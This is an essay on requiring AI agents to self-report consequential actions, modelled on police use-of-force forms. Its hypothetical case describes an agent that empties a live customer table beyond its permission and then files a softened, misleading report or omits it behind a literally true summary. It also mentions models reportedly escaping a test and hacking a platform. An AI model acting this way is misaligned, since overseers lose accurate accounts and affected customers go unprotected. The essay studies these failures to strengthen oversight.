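# Requiring AI agents to file incident reports on their own consequential actions

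## What a self-filed incident report is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can run commands, edit files, query a database, send email or place an order. Some of these actions can do damage, such as deleting the wrong files, spending money that nobody meant to spend or writing to strangers. The person who set the task will often be busy with something else at the time, since the point of using an agent was to save their attention.

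One way to find out about an AI agent's consequential actions would be to require the agent to report them. Police departments have a similar rule for their officers. An officer who uses physical force on someone must complete a use-of-force report, which a supervisor reads. Police departments have long experience with this arrangement and the ways it fails. Whether it could support the oversight of AI agents depends on how often agents would file when they should and whether anyone could trust their reports.

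An agent's work already leaves some records. To use a tool, an agent issues a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The software that runs the agent carries out the call and passes back the result. That software, not the agent, keeps the log of tool calls and their results. The agent writes the final summary, which is the message to its user when it stops work.

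A self-filed incident report is a structured account of one consequential action, filed by the agent that took it with someone responsible for oversight. An action is consequential if its effects reach outside the task, if it is hard to undo, or if it exceeds the agent's permission. The report differs from both the agent's log and its final summary. The log records everything without ranking it, so a disastrous command takes up one line among hundreds of harmless ones. The final summary covers the whole task and goes to a user who mainly wants to know whether the task is done, so a mishap can get lost among the good news. An incident report also has fixed fields, which make omissions visible, whereas the author of a free-form message can skip an awkward question without the reader noticing.

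Companies also report AI incidents to regulators. People write those reports, usually days after the event, and the law limits them to very serious harm. Someone at the company has to learn about the incident before anyone there can report it, and they could learn about it from the agent's own incident report.

### The deleted table

In a hypothetical case, a developer at a subscription company asks a coding agent to clear the test data out of the staging database, the practice copy that engineers use to try out changes. A leftover setting connects the agent to the live database instead. The log of the next half hour, in plain words, follows.

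| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07 | Delete all rows from the table "customers" | Deleted 48,210 rows |
| 14:09 | Show the name of the current database | "production" |
| 14:12 | List backups | Latest backup: 02:00 today |
| 14:31 | Restore "customers" from the 02:00 backup | Restored 47,930 rows |
| 14:36 | Switch to staging; delete all rows from "customers" | Deleted 312 rows |

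The deletion at 14:07 is consequential by every criterion. It affected real customers, the agent could only partly undo it, and the developer's permission covered only test data. By 14:36 the agent has also done what the developer asked. It could now file a full report or a softened one, among other possibilities.

| Field | Full report | Softened report |
|---|---|---|
| Action | At 14:07 I deleted all 48,210 rows of the live customer table. | While clearing test data, I found a problem with the customer table. |
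| Permission | I had permission to clear test data in staging. Nothing allowed me to change live data. | The task covered database clean-up. |
| Cause | A leftover setting pointed to the live database, and I did not check before I ran the command. | A leftover setting pointed to the wrong database. |
| Repair | At 14:31 I restored 47,930 rows from the 02:00 backup. | I restored the table from the latest backup. |
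| Remaining harm | 280 customer records are missing, and so are any changes that other customers made after 02:00. Sign-ins may have failed for 24 minutes. | Some recent records may need a refresh. |

Or the agent could file nothing and end with a literally true summary: "The test data is gone and the staging database is ready to use."

The missing report is an omission, meaning a reportable action that no report mentions. The softened report contains misstatements, which are claims that the record contradicts or does not support. The table was intact until the agent emptied it, so the agent did not find a problem with it, and a refresh will not bring back 280 records that no longer exist. But much of the softened report is accurate, because the setting did point to the wrong database and the agent did restore the table. A busy reader would conclude that the agent had dealt sensibly with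 someone else's mistake. If the company tracked only its reporting rate, the share of reportable actions for which the agent filed a report, it would count this event as a success.

Omissions are also harder to catch than misstatements. A sceptical reader can check the times and claims in a softened report against the log. If no report was filed, someone has to find the incident in the log itself or wait for one of the 280 customers to complain.

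### The police form

After forcing a man to the ground during an arrest, a police officer completes a form that covers the time and place, the kind of force, the reason for it, what the man was doing and any injuries. A supervisor reviews the form, may speak to witnesses, and judges whether the force fell within the department's policy. The officer's body camera may also have recorded the incident, if the officer had switched it on and it was pointing the right way.

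The police department of Boulder, Colorado, uses body-camera footage to check police reports in general. Its chief, Stephen Redfearn, told the COPS Office (2025), the community-policing office of the US Justice Department, that the officer signs the report, a first-line supervisor checks that it matches the footage, and the department will audit reports against the video every month. (An audit, here and below, is a check of a sample of events against a record that the report's author does not control.) Software now writes the first draft from the camera's audio, and because it cannot interpret the picture, departments encourage officers to narrate aloud what is happening. A supervisor who compares such a report with the soundtrack is therefore partly checking the officer's words against the officer's own narration, which leaves the picture as the only independent record.

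The form is useful even when there is video, mostly because hardly anyone has time to watch it. If a department has 200 officers on duty each day and each records three hours, 75 people would have to watch for eight hours a day to keep up with the 600 hours of footage. So supervisors watch footage when they have a reason to, such as a complaint, a lawsuit, or the officer's own form. The form works as an index to the video. Without it, the minute in which the man went to the ground could go unnoticed among hours of routine footage until the department deletes the file.

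An audit can have the same weakness. Boulder's audit, as Redfearn described it, starts from the reports and looks up the matching video. This is a reasonable way to catch a report that misdescribes an arrest, but it misses any arrest for which nobody filed a report.

A company that runs thousands of agent sessions a day can have trouble spotting a harmful action in its logs. For example, a log might show the same deletion command at 14:07 and 14:36, run on tables with the same name, when one deletion was part of the job and the other was a disaster. A person skimming the log could tell them apart only by noticing the database name or a row count that was larger than it should have been.

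### How officers and agents differ

The comparison has limits, and they bear on everything that follows.

An officer who admits to needless force can face discipline, a civil suit or a criminal charge, and so has personal reasons to shade the account. An AI agent has no career to protect and can't be sued, but it may have picked up a habit in training of making its work look successful, since people and automated graders tend to reward work that looks successful. That habit could soften a report as much as fear does. But it is far from clear that the threats and assurances used to get honest reports from officers would affect an agent at all.

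Unlike an officer, a single model may run as thousands of copies at the same time. By the time a supervisor reads about the deleted table, the copy that emptied it has probably finished its work, and the supervisor can't question it unless someone has saved its context (the text it was working from) and loads it again. A disciplinary record, if agents had one, would belong to the model together with its instructions and tools. A bad habit in one copy is likely to be present in the others, which makes it more dangerous than one officer's bad habit. It is also easier to measure, because ten thousand runs can expose a tendency that would surface only a handful of times in an officer's career.

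Agents usually leave a fuller record too. A body camera misses whatever happens behind the officer, while an agent's log holds each tool call in searchable text. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue accompanying an early-2026 risk assessment, collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its transcripts or logs, and the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging, but the catalogue relies mostly on public reporting, and an agent that had erased its traces well would be the least likely to appear in it. The catalogue also acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves.

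Even when a log is detailed and a second model can read all of it at little expense, the agent's own report can help in two ways. First, the agent may be able to supply some of what the log leaves out. The log of the deleted table does not include the failed sign-ins, which happened on other machines. It also does not show what the developer had allowed in a meeting the day before, or whether the agent had any reason to think it was in staging. Second, comparing the report with the log gives evidence of whether the agent describes its own conduct truthfully, which matters a good deal for all the work that nobody checks. Still, the case for the report is weaker here than in policing, and a company that could afford only one of the two should keep the log.

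Finally, a developer can retrain a model and change every copy that runs the new version at once, which a police chief cannot do with officers. This helps only if the developer knows what to correct. Training on the reports also carries a risk, because it may improve how they read without improving the conduct they describe.

### Who must report AI incidents now

Several laws already require incident reports about AI, and each of them puts the duty on a company.

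California passed the first such law in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, none of which requires a log.

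The reporting threshold is high. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. Another kind, closer to self-reporting, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. A false incident report could conceivably qualify, but only if the deception also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The state found that even this event fell short of the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI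 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company then asked the state to make developers monitor models for such conduct during training and evaluation.

New York's version has a stricter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's published text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027.

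A developer cannot report an incident it has not discovered, so an agent's failure to report one can delay the start of these clocks. An agent's report that arrives in a company inbox might supply the "facts sufficient" for reasonable belief under New York's rule, so a company could come to see such reports as a liability.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, broadly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. Article 73 was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but its practical start date is now less clear. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. Article 73 is in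 a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, so much of it will probably not have a practical effect until the later dates.

The approach behind the American laws is summed up as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. Requiring agents to report their own incidents would repeat that arrangement one level down, with the company checking the agent.

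None of these laws would require a report on the deleted table. The California and New York laws impose no duties on the company that lost its customer records, because it uses a model but hasn't trained one. The model's developer did train one, but it wouldn't have to report the deletion either, because nobody died and the damage is far below a billion dollars. In Europe, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, and clearing out a test database doesn't resemble any of them. A rule requiring the agent to report its deletion would have to come from the company that runs the agent or the developer that trained it, and it would need a far lower threshold than any legislature has set.

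## Which actions trigger a report

A trigger is the rule that decides which actions require a report. A police trigger usually combines a list of acts with severity levels, a deadline and a form. The Oakland Police Department's *3rd Quarterly Report* for 2021 describes the four levels used in Oakland, California. Level 1 is force that kills someone or creates a substantial risk of death. Level 2 includes police-dog bites, baton blows and injuries that need hospital treatment. Level 3 includes pepper spray, Tasers and kicks. Level 4 includes pointing a gun at someone, bending a wrist to control a person, and most takedowns. The level determines how much work follows. For example, an officer who points a gun must report it, but the department does not have to run a full investigation.

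Some police departments set deadlines for reviewers as well as officers. In Detroit, a supervisor must go to the scene and review the report before the end of the shift, while Chicago gives its review unit 30 days. Both examples come from *Executive Review of Philadelphia Police Department's Pointed Firearm Events* (2020), in which the Police Advisory Commission, Philadelphia's civilian oversight body, compared 13 departments.

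The fields on the form limit what anyone can learn from it later. In 2018 officers in Washington, D.C., pointed guns at people 292 times, and they reported that the person had been compliant beforehand in 35% of incidents. A form with only a free-text box would probably not have produced that figure. Cleveland forbids stock phrases such as "furtive movement" unless the officer adds supporting detail, presumably because such phrases fit almost any encounter.

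### What counts as force

The United States has about 18,000 police departments and no common definition of force, according to *Police use of force data 'a huge mess' across the U.S* (Jacoby, 2019). The FBI's national collection covers only shots fired at someone, deaths and serious injuries. Departments' own rules cover more, but they vary more for milder acts. *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force* (Garner, Hickman and colleagues, 2018) used a 2013 federal survey of 2,826 agencies to calculate what share of the agencies that authorise an act also require a record of it. The share was 96% for using a handgun, 87% for a takedown, 54% for displaying a handgun and 49% for displaying an electrical weapon. Displaying a gun leaves no wound or spent cartridge, so agencies are least likely to require reports of the acts that leave the least other evidence.

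Ten of the 13 departments in the Philadelphia comparison required officers to document pointing a gun, while Los Angeles, New York and Philadelphia did not. Chicago required a notification but did not classify the act as force, so an officer who only pointed a gun did not have to complete the usual force report. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's model policy *Firearms and Other Deadly Force* treats even unholstering a gun as deadly force.

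Some exemptions depend on what the officer meant to do. Earlier definitions from the City of Albuquerque exempted an "inadvertent covering of an individual with a weapon" from reporting. An auditor can see on video where the gun was pointing, but not whether the officer meant to point it there. The same exemption would be a serious mistake for AI agents. It would have excused the agent that emptied the live customer table from reporting, because the agent did so inadvertently.

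An act can also go unreported because the rule covers only a related kind of act. In a 2017 Philadelphia case, an officer drew a gun on an unarmed motorist, and plain-clothes colleagues arrived with their guns drawn too. All of them filed force reports about the hold they had used to restrain the man, and none reported the guns. Philadelphia did not require officers to report pointing a gun, so they had broken no reporting rule. But a supervisor who saw only those reports would have pictured a much milder encounter.

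The wording of Oakland's rule on reporting force let officers avoid filing some reports. *Further Evidence Emerges that the Oakland Police Under-Reported Use of Force Incidents*, by the East Bay Express, traced the problem to a 34-page order that defined the "low ready" position twice. Page 6 exempted a gun held at 45 degrees or less, but page 24 added that the gun must not be pointing at a person, so aiming at someone's legs was reportable. Many officers either did not know this or treated the rule as a loophole. Reported force fell by 75% between 2012 and 2017, and the department offered the trend as an example to other police forces, according to The Appeal. After the chief ruled that pointing a gun at any part of a person counts, officers reported a "marked increase" in gun-pointing. Use of force probably did fall, but by less than reported. New York officers have similarly recorded some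 street stops as lesser encounters that need no stop report.

An agent could avoid triggering a report without intending to. Overwriting a file with an empty one destroys its contents, but a trigger that lists only deletions would miss it. Similarly, a trigger that lists only emails would miss a calendar invitation sent to a stranger. A definition based on effects, such as data lost or a stranger contacted, is harder to evade than a list of commands, but it is also harder for software to apply.

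### Gun-pointing reports and shootings

There is some evidence that a reporting duty changes conduct. *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) compared rates of fatal police shootings across more than 1,100 city and county departments. It combined data on 5,141 shootings between 2000 and 2015 from Fatal Encounters, a volunteer-built and fact-checked catalogue of deaths, with census data and a 2013 federal survey of departments' policies. The only policy associated with significantly lower death rates was requiring a report when an officer points a gun but does not fire. About 46% of the agencies had some version of this rule. In Good Authority, Jennings and Rubado estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted it. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

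Jennings and Rubado do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their interviews suggested that the departments most committed to good practice may be the ones that choose this rule, and those departments might shoot fewer people anyway. Also, the survey recorded policies in 2013, but the data on deaths go back to 2000. Dallas adopted its rule in January 2013 and New Orleans in June of that year, so for departments like these, most of the period came before the rule.

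Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021), in *Injury Prevention*, compared police shootings in Dallas in the ten years before the rule with those in the six years after it. They summarised the results in an op-ed reproduced by Grits for Breakfast (2021), a Texas blog on criminal justice. Shootings fell from 15.3 a year to 13.0. Among those that involved a real or perceived gun, the share in which officers mistook something like a phone for a gun fell from 18% to 4%.

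The drop in mistaken shootings is striking, but it is based on few cases. Dallas had about 78 shootings after the rule, at 13 a year, so the 4% that were mistaken amount to three at most. The overall decline began in late 2015, nearly three years after the rule took effect, and other things had changed by then. The city's police chief believed its training had led to a 40% drop in shootings by police, Police Magazine reported. Dallas also exempted guns drawn while serving warrants or making felony stops, so the rule left out many of the situations where officers are most likely to draw.

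Both studies count shootings, which gives them one advantage over Oakland's statistics, because a department can relabel the pointing of a gun much more easily than a shooting. I think they are decent evidence that the rule does no harm and weaker evidence that it saves lives.

Jennings and Rubado suggest two ways the rule could work: officers may take it as a sign that the department is serious about avoiding needless force, and the prospect of paperwork may make them hesitate.

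Requiring an agent to fill in a form before it runs a risky command could create a useful pause, even though an agent doesn't dread paperwork as a person might. The agent in the deleted-table case checked the name of the database at 14:09, two minutes after emptying the table. If it had needed to enter that name on a form first, it would probably have discovered the mistake before deleting the 48,210 rows.

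### Five triggers for the deleted table

Five candidate triggers give different results for the three actions in which the agent changed data.

| Trigger | 14:07 Empty live table | 14:31 Restore live table | 14:36 Empty staging table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | Report | No report | Report |
| Affects outsiders | Report | Report | No report |
| Exceeds permission | Report | Report | No report |
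| Exposes data | No report | No report | No report |
| Weakens a check | No report | No report | No report |

Irreversibility is the easiest trigger to automate, because software can detect a deletion command before it runs. But it also produces a false alarm at 14:36, when the agent was doing its job. The software has to identify irreversible actions by the type of command, because nobody knew at 14:07 how much the backup would recover.

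The permission trigger separates the two deletions correctly only if someone has written the permission down in a form that software can apply, such as "staging only". An agent left to decide for itself will see no reason to report at 14:07, because it doesn't learn that it is in the wrong database until 14:09. The duty to report therefore has to cover actions that turn out to have exceeded permission, with the time limit running from when the agent gets the evidence.

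Although the restore was a sensible repair, it also sets off both the permission trigger and the outsider trigger, because the agent again changed live data without permission and customers ended up with records from 02:00. Whether the restore needs a separate report depends partly on how incidents are counted. Police departments have the same problem when several officers use force on one person. Garner and colleagues estimated that an average incident involves about one and a half officers' reports, so counting reports overstates the number of incidents. A team of agents working on one database could inflate the number much further.

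The last two triggers don't apply here, but they would if the story were slightly different. One would apply if the agent had copied the customer table to a public file-sharing site for safekeeping, and the other if it had switched off a prompt that asks for confirmation before any deletion in the live database. Switching off the prompt harms nobody by itself, but a report about it is useful because it could arrive before the next deletion.

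### A million sessions a day

A trigger that combined all five tests would miss less, but it would also create more reports for someone to handle. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, give a rough idea of how many there might be. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. Of the 355,942 tool calls in those sessions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands. The patterns included forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared code history; hard resets, which discard unsaved changes to the code; and recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything inside.

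That is about one matching command for every five sessions. At a million sessions a day, the same rate would produce about 196,000 forms a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

The true figure for consequential actions could be well above or below this. Many recursive deletes only clear temporary files that the agent created. But the patterns that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe may not catch a command that empties a database table, and they do not cover purchases or messages to strangers. The sessions all involved coding, so agents that book travel or answer customers would need a separate count.

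Police departments have run into the same problem on a smaller scale. After San Francisco began to require a report for every pointed gun, officers filed 3,130 in 15 months, nearly 70% of all force incidents, according to Police Magazine's *Critics Slam San Francisco Police for Pointing Guns* (2017). On February 15, 2020, Oakland's police department widened its trigger by adding "type 32", a category for any force used to overcome resistance that its other 31 types did not cover, even if nobody was hurt. The extra reports and reviews slowed the response to emergency and other calls, and twelve days later the department removed type 32 from its standard reporting.

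Officers still had to write the code "K32" in their ordinary police reports and in the notes attached to their camera footage. But the incidents no longer went into the department's force database, so auditors looking for arrests with no reported force could not screen out type 32 cases. A quarter of the officers in the audit's sample also left the code off their footage. The department later updated the rules, and an audit by the Oakland Police Department (2023) found that only one of 77 officers had failed to report type 32 force properly.

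Severity levels can reduce the workload while preserving the record. Software could log each of an agent's minor actions as a one-line database entry with the time, command, target and result, which nobody would need to read unless a pattern emerged. A more serious action would require a full form, which a second model could check. The most serious would alert a person immediately. If one in a hundred of the 196,000 daily forms reached a person, about 20 reviewers could handle them.

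An agent that could set its own level might again be tempted to relabel its actions. It might call the 14:07 deletion routine cleanup, and no one would read the form. New Orleans requires supervisors to raise the level of any use of force that seems to have been categorised too low. For agents, software could set the starting level from facts such as whether the database is live and how many rows were deleted, and let the agent raise the level but not lower it.

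### Who opens the form

The simplest trigger is an instruction to file a report whenever the agent takes a consequential action. This can cover harms that nobody thought to list, but it relies on the agent to recognize that an action was consequential and report it. Agents may not do this reliably, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final summaries refer to only about one action in eleven. If the agent files nothing, the reviewer can't tell from the inbox whether the session was harmless.

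Alternatively, the software that runs the agent could open a numbered form whenever a listed tool call occurs, and the agent would have to complete it. If it did not, the form would remain in the system with empty fields, and a reviewer could follow up without searching the log. Chicago, Cleveland and Detroit use a partial version of this by requiring police officers to announce over the radio when they point a gun. The radio call leaves a record even if the officer never files the written report, but the officer still has to make the call.

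Software can also fill in the facts that an agent might soften or get wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that an incident report include relevant parts of the log with sensitive details removed, the exact model and system version, and a description of each tool and what it allows the agent to do. Software could supply nearly all of this. The agent would add what it thought it was permitted to do, why it acted and what harm it thought remained. In the deleted-table case, the agent's sentence "I found a problem with the customer table" would then appear next to an automatic entry showing that the agent had deleted 48,210 rows from it.

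The cause field also needs structure. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into the system's design, the context of the task, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The leftover setting was part of the context, while the failure to check the database name was the agent's own error, which the softened report left out. A form with a separate field for each kind of cause would make the omission obvious. The agent's explanation would still need checking, since a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Even well-completed forms will not prevent incidents unless someone analyzes them, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent.

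Opening a form could also preserve the evidence. Chicago supervisors must make sure the department keeps any video of a pointed gun. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. Opening a form automatically could trigger the extension before anyone had decided whether the incident was serious.

*AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents while an agent is running, tries to contain and repair the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The paper tests it on agents that write code, operate computers, and control robots or other physical bodies. People had to judge whether an incident had occurred, and some incidents could not be repaired because the agent's action was irreversible.

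A list of tool calls can miss consequential actions, however. If an agent writes a script that deletes a table and then runs the script, the call that does the damage contains only a file name. Monitoring the effect would help with this, since the database could open a form whenever a live table lost more than a set share of its rows, whatever command was responsible.

Other harms don't appear in any single tool call. An agent might send a stranger 40 polite emails, each within its permissions, or make 20 purchases that each fall just below the spending limit. It might read a confidential file, as its task requires, and an hour later include a detail from it in a public post. Software can count emails and add up purchases if someone has thought to set a limit, but recognising the confidential detail takes judgement about the whole session.

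For these cases, the software could open a short form at the end of every session. The agent would have to answer yes or no on whether anything in the session had affected outsiders, exceeded permission or exposed data. An agent that had caused harm would then have to either report it or answer "no", and a reviewer could check that answer against the log.

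## How often police force goes unreported

A police department can require officers to report force and still not know how many reports are missing. New York City's police inspector general has looked for missing reports by searching other arrest paperwork.

### New York's force form

Until June 2016, officers in the New York Police Department (NYPD) recorded force on several different forms, which covered only some incidents. The department then introduced a single force form, the Threat, Resistance, or Injury worksheet. Officers must complete it when they use reportable force on a member of the public or when someone uses force on them. A supervisor then reviews it. The policy divides reportable force into three levels, from physical takedowns to deadly force, according to NYPD (2018).

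The Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) is part of the city's Department of Investigation and is independent of the police. In February 2018 it published *An Investigation of NYPD's New Force Reporting System*, a report on whether officers were completing the form. According to OIG-NYPD's *Fifth Annual Report* (2019), investigators examined more than 30,000 pages of police documents and interviewed precinct supervisors and members of the bureau that oversaw the form. The investigation covered September to November 2016 and May to July 2017.

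The investigators had no complete list of uses of force to compare the forms with, so they searched for signs of force in documents that officers write for other purposes. One was the arrest report, where officers mark "Yes" or "No" in a "Force Used" field. Every "Yes" should have had a matching force form, but in 2016, 36.2% did not. By 2017 the share had fallen to 10%, according to 100 Percent Bronx's *DOI Investigation Finds Non-Compliance by NYPD with New Use-of-Force Reporting Requirement* (2018), a local blog's copy of the official press release.

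That is a large improvement, but it covers only officers who had already acknowledged force on the arrest report. The department's software may also have helped them. By the time the investigation came out, it created a force-form number whenever an officer marked "Yes". If it already did so in mid-2017, the 10% were officers who failed to complete a form that the software had started for them.

The investigators also looked at arrests for resisting arrest, where force is likely. In at least 30% of these cases from the 2016 period, the officer marked "No" for force on the arrest report but filed a force form reporting it. In a 2017 sample, the share was 55.9%. The department calculated its force statistics from arrest reports, so force that officers had recorded on the right form could still be missing from the city's figures.

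The figure for 2017 may be higher because officers filed more force forms. A false "No" on an arrest report shows up in this comparison only if a force form contradicts it, so more forms would have exposed more false answers even if officers' answers were no less accurate than before.

The investigators found Medical Treatment of Prisoner forms on which officers described using force, even though those officers had marked "No" for force used on the arrest report and filed no force form.

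An invented example shows why these last cases matter so much. Suppose that officers use force in 1,000 arrests and leave the following records.

| | Force form filed | No force form |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest report marked "Yes" | 450 | 50 |
| Arrest report marked "No" | 300 | 200 |

An auditor who starts from the "Yes" answers will find 50 of 500 forms missing, or 10%. The true figure is 250 of 1,000, or 25%. Most of the difference comes from the 200 arrests where force was used but neither record shows it, and the auditor doesn't know how many of these there are.

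Statisticians sometimes use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, to estimate the size of such a hidden group from the overlap between two lists. If marking "Yes" had nothing to do with filing the form, officers who marked "No" would also skip the form 10% of the time. Since that group filed 300 forms, about 33 would be missing. This estimate is much too low because the two records are related. The software creates a form number only after a "Yes", so an officer who marks "No" doesn't get one, and an officer who leaves force out of one document is probably more likely to leave it out of the other. New York's 10% therefore likely understates the share of forms that were missing overall.

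The department emphasised the improvement. Assistant Chief Matthew Pontillo told Newsday that compliance had risen from between 60% and 65% in late 2016, when the reporting system was "in its infancy", to more than 90%. These percentages restate the inspector general's figures as compliance rather than non-compliance, so they also leave out the officers who marked "No". Pontillo added that the department would check random samples of body-camera video for force and compare it with the reports, which would have been a good way to find incidents that appeared in neither record.

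### Excessive force with no form

Seven years later, the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, checked 25 incidents identified from outside the police department's own paperwork. In each, the Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints about New York officers, had substantiated an allegation of excessive force. The department agreed that 17 of the incidents required a force form. Officers had not prepared one for four of those 17, or 24%, according to the Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025).

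With only 17 cases, even a random sample would be compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 50%. These cases were also unusual, since someone had complained about each of them and the board had upheld the complaint. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often officers across the city fail to report force. But forms were still missing for some of the most serious cases years after the department had announced compliance of over 90%.

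The board had found excessive force in all of the other eight incidents, yet the department did not accept that they required a form. It may have had a good reason in each case, but a department that decides which incidents count can raise its reporting rate by counting fewer of them. Oakland's officers similarly reduced the number of reportable incidents when they treated a lowered gun as exempt.

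The Comptroller asked the department to review a sample of footage from certain street encounters, including stops that a reasonable person would not feel free to leave, and to check whether officers had used force and, if so, filed the form. The department replied that this was "under consideration", according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025). It agreed to ensure that officers complete a form for every use of force, and said that it essentially did this already. Both answers are hard to reconcile with the four missing forms and with what Pontillo had promised in 2018.

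Footage would not reveal every unreported use of force. The department could not find 36% of a sample of more than 12,000 videos that should have matched 911 dispatches. In 18% of the 7,797 videos it did have, officers had started recording late or stopped early. Some recordings may be missing for legitimate reasons, because the Comptroller also advised the department to exclude from its reviews any interactions that officers need not record. Still, an officer who switches on the camera late can miss the seconds in which the force happened, and the footage will then give no sign that a report is missing.

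### Why officers do not file

Confusion about the rules is the best-documented cause. Precinct supervisors told the inspector general's investigators that they were unsure which incidents to report and how. The policy defined force used against officers, but it only listed the three levels of force used by officers without defining it. Many officers did not know whether certain actions counted. Officers may also have been unsure whose force to record on the arrest report. The inspector general wanted them to mark "Yes" if any officer had used force, and the department later split the field into one part for the arresting officer and another for those assisting.

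The police department has since adopted a clear definition and added a narrative section to the form, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026), which tracks the outcome of each recommendation. The police department had at first rejected most of the 25 recommendations and re-engaged with them only from 2019, according to OIG-NYPD's *Ninth Annual Report* (2023). But a better definition cannot fully solve underreporting, because the police department agreed that the four missing forms in the Comptroller's sample were required, at least once an auditor had asked.

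A second cause is that nothing prompts the officer to file. Among officers who marked "Yes", the share of missing forms fell by more than two-thirds in less than a year, and OIG-NYPD credits technology with helping. But by 2017 officers had also had more time to get used to the form, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. The inspector general wanted the software to prompt officers in other situations too, such as when they entered a charge of resisting arrest or recorded an injury. That could have reached the officers who marked "No". The department had accepted this idea in principle by April 2019 but had rejected it by April 2026. It could have easily tested whether prompts work by turning them on in half of its precincts and comparing the results.

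The department also refused to require officers to submit force forms by the end of their shift. It argued that a supervisor must already sign any pending forms by then, and that a general rule requires officers to report without delay. The inspector general answered that supervisors can only sign forms that officers have submitted, so the signature rule does little about missing ones. This seems right, and the department has a firm deadline for reports on fired guns. Precinct supervisors said that entries became harder to verify as more time passed before the review.

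Workload is a plausible cause, since officers already have an arrest report to write and may be near the end of a shift. But the New York figures do not separate its effect from that of other causes. The inspector general recommended specially trained supervisors for the busiest precincts, which suggests a concern that reviewers there would miss things. The department could test this by comparing reporting rates on busy and quiet shifts. If workload matters, a larger share of forms should be missing on busy shifts, including forms for minor force that officers have no reason to hide.

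If officers instead omit reports to avoid trouble, more should be missing when the force was excessive or the person was badly hurt. The Comptroller's 24% for excessive force is higher than the 10% from 2017, but the figures come from different years and different kinds of cases, and the margin of error on the 24% easily includes 10%. Cleveland's police review board also found no force report in two cases where it ruled the force excessive, which are worth investigating but too few to establish a pattern.

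The 2018 evidence fits carelessness or confusion better than concealment. An officer trying to hide force would be unlikely to describe it on a medical form, or to mark "No" on the arrest report and then file a force form. An officer might have wanted to keep force out of the arrest report in particular, since prosecutors can read it, but this would be a risky way to hide it. However, the investigators' method was bound to favour innocent explanations, because they found unreported force mainly where officers had written about it somewhere else, which an officer hiding it would have tried to avoid. So although many omissions were probably careless, the investigation cannot show that deliberate ones were rare.

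The last cause is supervisors who let missing forms go uncorrected. There is good evidence of lapses in supervision, but it doesn't show whether supervisors tolerated the missing forms or never noticed them. The inspector general found that supervisors had failed to enter force-form details in precinct logs, complete required steps when investigating force, and send quarterly reports to headquarters. The Comptroller found similar lapses with body cameras. Sergeants are supposed to review five randomly chosen videos each month and complete a worksheet, but the department could not produce the worksheets for 87 of the 165 months that the auditors requested. Weak discipline may have contributed, and the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2015) had criticised it before the new form existed.

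In 2019 the inspector general recommended that desk officers note force in the precinct log as a separate check on the force forms. By 2026 the office had decided that this was no longer applicable, because digital arrest reports effectively indicate when officers use force and a log entry would duplicate them. But officers had often wrongly marked "No" on arrest reports, and a log entry could catch such errors if someone other than the arresting officer wrote it.

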